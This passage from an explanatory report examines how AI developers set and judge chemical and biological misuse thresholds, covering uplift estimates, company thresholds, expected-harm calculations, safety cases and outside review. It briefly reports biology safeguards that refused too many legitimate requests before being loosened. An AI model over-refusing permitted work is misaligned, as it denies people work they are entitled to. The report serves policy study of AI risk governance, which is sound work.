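They do describe such a threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would be crossed if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance that the attack succeeds. This rule is cautious because a model would need the extra safeguards even if experts thought AI most likely raised the chance by only 30%, as long as they gave more than a 10%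 probability to at least a doubling.

One of the two missing kinds of evidence is a test that still leaves room for better models to score higher, that more than one company has validated, and that covers the whole chain. The table gives the paper's assessment of three existing candidates.

| Test | Room for higher scores | Validated beyond one company | Covers the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
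| Written questions about planning | No | Yes | No |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's trials with human participants | Not a fixed test | No | Nearly, but only in the laboratory |

The other missing evidence is an estimate of uplift, with a range, for each stage that depends on materials and practical skill. A RAND Corporation study compared people with and without AI, but scored whole attack plans rather than separate stages. SaferAI estimated uplift for separate stages, but for cyberattacks. The paper also finds no test specific to the release stage, and it leaves the disputes over alternative routes and linked stages to a future panel.

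Anterola and colleagues need to better justify their proposal to count uplift only if it is concentrated at the difficult physical stages. They reason that gains in planning leave the overall chance of success unchanged, which is true only if planning already succeeds nearly every time. When an attack requires every stage to succeed, doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the overall chance. Attackers may still have room to improve at planning even if AI models have mastered a test of planning knowledge.

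Some decisions don't have to wait for the missing evidence. If a developer can't show that uplift at the physical stages is small, it can't certify the risk as tolerable, but it can still restrict access. A government can still compare safeguards that act on those stages.

### How companies decide now

Companies currently state their thresholds in words. The table paraphrases the versions that Anterola and colleagues collected, which were current in April 2026, except for Anthropic's upper threshold, which is based on the later wording.

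| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons ("CB-1") | Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones ("CB-2") |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 ("High") | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the full technical work without people ("Critical") |
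| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None published |

None of these thresholds includes a probability or a death toll, though Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm without quantifying it. OpenAI uses a fixed comparison with 2021, so its baseline does not rise with every release.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. When a developer is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold, treating the model as if it had is a reasonable substitute for an upper bound, because the developer must then act unless it can rule the capability out.

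Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September 2026, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, the company's lower threshold. Anthropic judged that its filters, access controls and security measures made the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". It didn't express that judgment as expected deaths or a yearly probability.

The upper threshold, CB-2, was harder to judge. In its system card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called its finding that the model fell short "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

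The evidence for that decision was mixed. Reviewers scored the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts found the help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. No reviewer gave it a 4. But in a separate exercise, generalist and specialist teams used AI to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell their plans apart. One generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. That looks a lot like AI replacing scarce expertise, although there were only five teams, the task was defensive, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

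Anthropic applied extra restrictions on biological research to Mythos 5.1 even though it was unclear whether the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold. The main practical question was therefore what to do under that uncertainty. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes levels between the two thresholds, defined by how far AI has weakened the bottlenecks in an attack.

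An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the CB-2 decision but found that the decision depended too heavily on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the test may have understated the model's ability.

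In November 2026 Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either. Graders estimated that someone without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans its users made, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it. He also doubted the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The results can show that a model has improved, but without a cut-off fixed in advance, nobody outside the company can predict when an improvement will lead to stricter safeguards.

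### What expected harm hides

Replacing verbal thresholds with a limit on expected deaths would make them easier to compare, but the average has weaknesses of its own. For extreme events, it can depend mostly on the least certain number in the model. Suppose an attack kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than x is

P(more than x deaths) = √(1,000 / x)

up to some worst case. Half of such attacks would kill fewer than 4,000 people. If the worst possible toll is one million, the average is about 62,000 deaths. If it is 100 million, the average is about 631,000. The analyst has changed only the worst case, which nobody has observed, and the average has risen tenfold. The chance of more than 100,000 deaths is 10% in both versions, so a decision-maker who sees the chances of exceeding several tolls has a steadier basis for comparison.

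A decision-maker could give rare disasters more weight than a simple average does by raising each death toll to the power of 1.2 before averaging. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 200,000 deaths would then count 6.3 times as much as 20 deaths every year. Any choice of exponent, including 1, is a value judgement.

To compare deaths with the cost of safeguards, a government must also decide how much preventing a death is worth in money. Economists often start from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the "value of a statistical life". Of the four hypothetical safeguards priced earlier, a government would buy two if it used a value of $2.5 million, three at $10 million and all four at $20 million.

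Anterola and colleagues measure biological harm in casualties because they consider converting casualties into money open to dispute. Payments for small personal risks provide little evidence of what a society would give up to avoid losing a tenth of its people. These payments also depend on income, so a calculation that used local values would assign a lower monetary value to deaths in a poor country.

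The total number of expected deaths also doesn't show who bears the risk. Spread over eight billion people, the invented attack's 38 expected deaths a year are an annual risk of about one in 200 million per person. A rule that tolerated any annual risk below one in a million per person would allow up to 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. Most of the people exposed would have no say in whether a company released the model and no share in its profits.

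The burdens of safeguards also fall unevenly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut its blocks on biology questions by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. Fable 5, the publicly available model, still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change directly benefited the biologists who regained access, but any added risk from it fell on everyone.

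Anthropic also reduces this conflict by offering the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version.

### Other ways to decide

A fixed prohibition avoids averaging. International treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, whatever benefit a government might expect from them, and some campaigners want similar "red lines" for AI. A prohibition is easy to state and hard to bargain away, but someone still has to decide what it covers, and a broad one stops useful research while developers can stay just outside a narrow one.

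According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and colleagues propose that developers should have to provide deterministic guarantees against events that society considers categorically unacceptable, and use probabilistic assessment for other events. A regulator might first reject any design that allowed a prohibited event, then compare the remaining designs by their expected harm and cost.

The proposal requires guarantees that developers can't always give. A developer can guarantee that an AI system will not operate a piece of equipment by never connecting the two, but it can't guarantee that a general-purpose model will never give anyone dangerous help, because filters only make such help less likely. Even a mathematical proof applies only if its assumptions match the real system. For misuse, the proposal may therefore work best as a short list of forbidden connections and permissions, with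 probabilities used for everything else. Taken literally, giving absolute priority to preventing the prohibited events would also require unlimited spending to reduce ever smaller chances of them.

A developer can also defend a release with a safety case, like the one Clymer and colleagues sketched. Jackson and colleagues think a safety case should use a risk model's results as evidence rather than replace the model, because safety cases don't try to cover every risk or estimate how large each one is. A safety case does make gaps easier to challenge. For example, the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned AI divides its argument into eight main claims, and a reviewer can directly challenge the one that says the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

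The argument takes work to write and check, and the people writing it may look mainly for supporting evidence. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. If a conclusion required eight independent claims and each had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 66%.

Another approach is to choose a safeguard that does reasonably well under many assumptions. Suppose a government can afford only one of the three safeguards in the table of invented models. The regret of a choice is the number of additional deaths that the best choice would have prevented.

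| Safeguard | Regret, low model | Regret, scaled-up model | Regret, expert-heavy model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI help | 0 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Faster medical response | 6 | 60 | 28 | 60 |
| Watch well-funded programmes | 14 | 140 | 0 | 140 |

The medical response is never the best choice, but its maximum regret is lower than that of any other option. If the scaled-up model is right, choosing the medical response would lead to 60 more deaths a year than the best choice. For a government deciding between the scaled-up and expert-heavy models, the medical response is better on average than restricting AI help only if the government gives the expert-heavy model more than a 37% chance of being right.

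This method doesn't require a probability for each model, but an analyst still has to choose which models to include. Without the expert-heavy model, restricting AI help would have no regret. The analyst could therefore change the recommendation by adding or omitting one extreme model.

### How people can misuse the numbers

An estimate can be more precise than the evidence behind it justifies. Anthropic's trials in 2025 estimated that Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores 1.82-fold and that Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just below a threshold of two that the company had set in advance. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the estimates had no confidence intervals. A result 0.03 below the threshold therefore doesn't show that the true effect was below two.

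Participants in Jackson's workshop doubted that complicated models were worth building with such poor data, because the results can look accurate while depending on badly supported assumptions. They thought estimates to the nearest power of ten might be a more honest goal. Such estimates would often be enough to rank safeguards whose effects differ widely, but not to certify that a risk close to a limit is below it.

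A developer that wants to release a model can also lower its risk estimate by choosing convenient assumptions that fit the evidence. Suppose the evidence allows each of the four success rates in the invented attack to be half or twice its central value. Choosing the low value every time cuts expected deaths from 38 to 2.4 a year, and choosing the high value every time raises them to 608. A reader who saw only one of these results could find each input defensible and still be badly misled. Competition encourages convenient choices, because a company with a strict method may lose business to one that uses a lenient method and claims to meet the same standard.

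Changing the threshold can have the same effect as changing the estimate. The Next Web reports that CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers develop novel weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold.

The change has a reasonable explanation. In April 2026, before the August report set out the new wording, Anthropic had said that many models already met the old wording if it was read literally, and that this reading didn't match the risk it was concerned about. The extra restrictions on Mythos 5 and 5.1 also suggest that the company did not use the change to avoid all further precautions. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or loosening it for convenience if the same company writes the threshold,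 runs the tests and announces the result. Committing to the threshold, the inputs and the consequences before testing would make this easier to judge, as would publishing the result under a critic's assumptions next to the result under the company's own.

### Who should see, build and check the models

Publishing a whole model would let critics find mistakes, but it could also show attackers which stages are hardest and which defences are weak. Participants in Jackson's workshop favoured several levels of access, with general findings for the public and detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Some participants thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact values, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

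Publishing a model's structure and approximate effects, but not its exact numbers, works better for ranking safeguards than for certifying that total risk is below a limit. Readers can use the published information to check whether a ranking makes sense. To check the total, they need the exact numbers, so the public would have to rely on a reviewer who had seen them.

Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. One safeguard is to have the outside reviewer, not the company, confirm that each redaction is necessary. The workshop also discussed legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk in good faith before they have a remedy. Without this protection, a developer has a reason not to record a dangerous scenario it finds.

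Some participants wanted developers to build at least the basic risk models, since they know the most about their own systems, and wanted outside evaluators to challenge those models with independent information. Evaluators should not also sell services to the companies they audit. Assigning evaluators at random would stop companies from choosing sympathetic ones, although a small field may have few qualified people who have never worked for a developer.

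METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written with access to some private material, concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The reviewed section concerned AI that automates research, not weapons. Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside check of its chemical and biological assessment for Mythos 5.1. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can demand an external audit of the risk reports but had not done so by August 2026.

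A single company's auditor can't easily compare models across the industry. Workshop participants considered an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares independently built models and summarises them for governments. They also noted that because the panel works by consensus, governments that prefer lower estimates can put pressure on its conclusions. For incident reports, they pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives information that airlines were reluctant to give directly to their regulator. A similar neutral body for AI could collect reports of near misses from competing developers, including safeguard failures that no single company's risk model would otherwise include.
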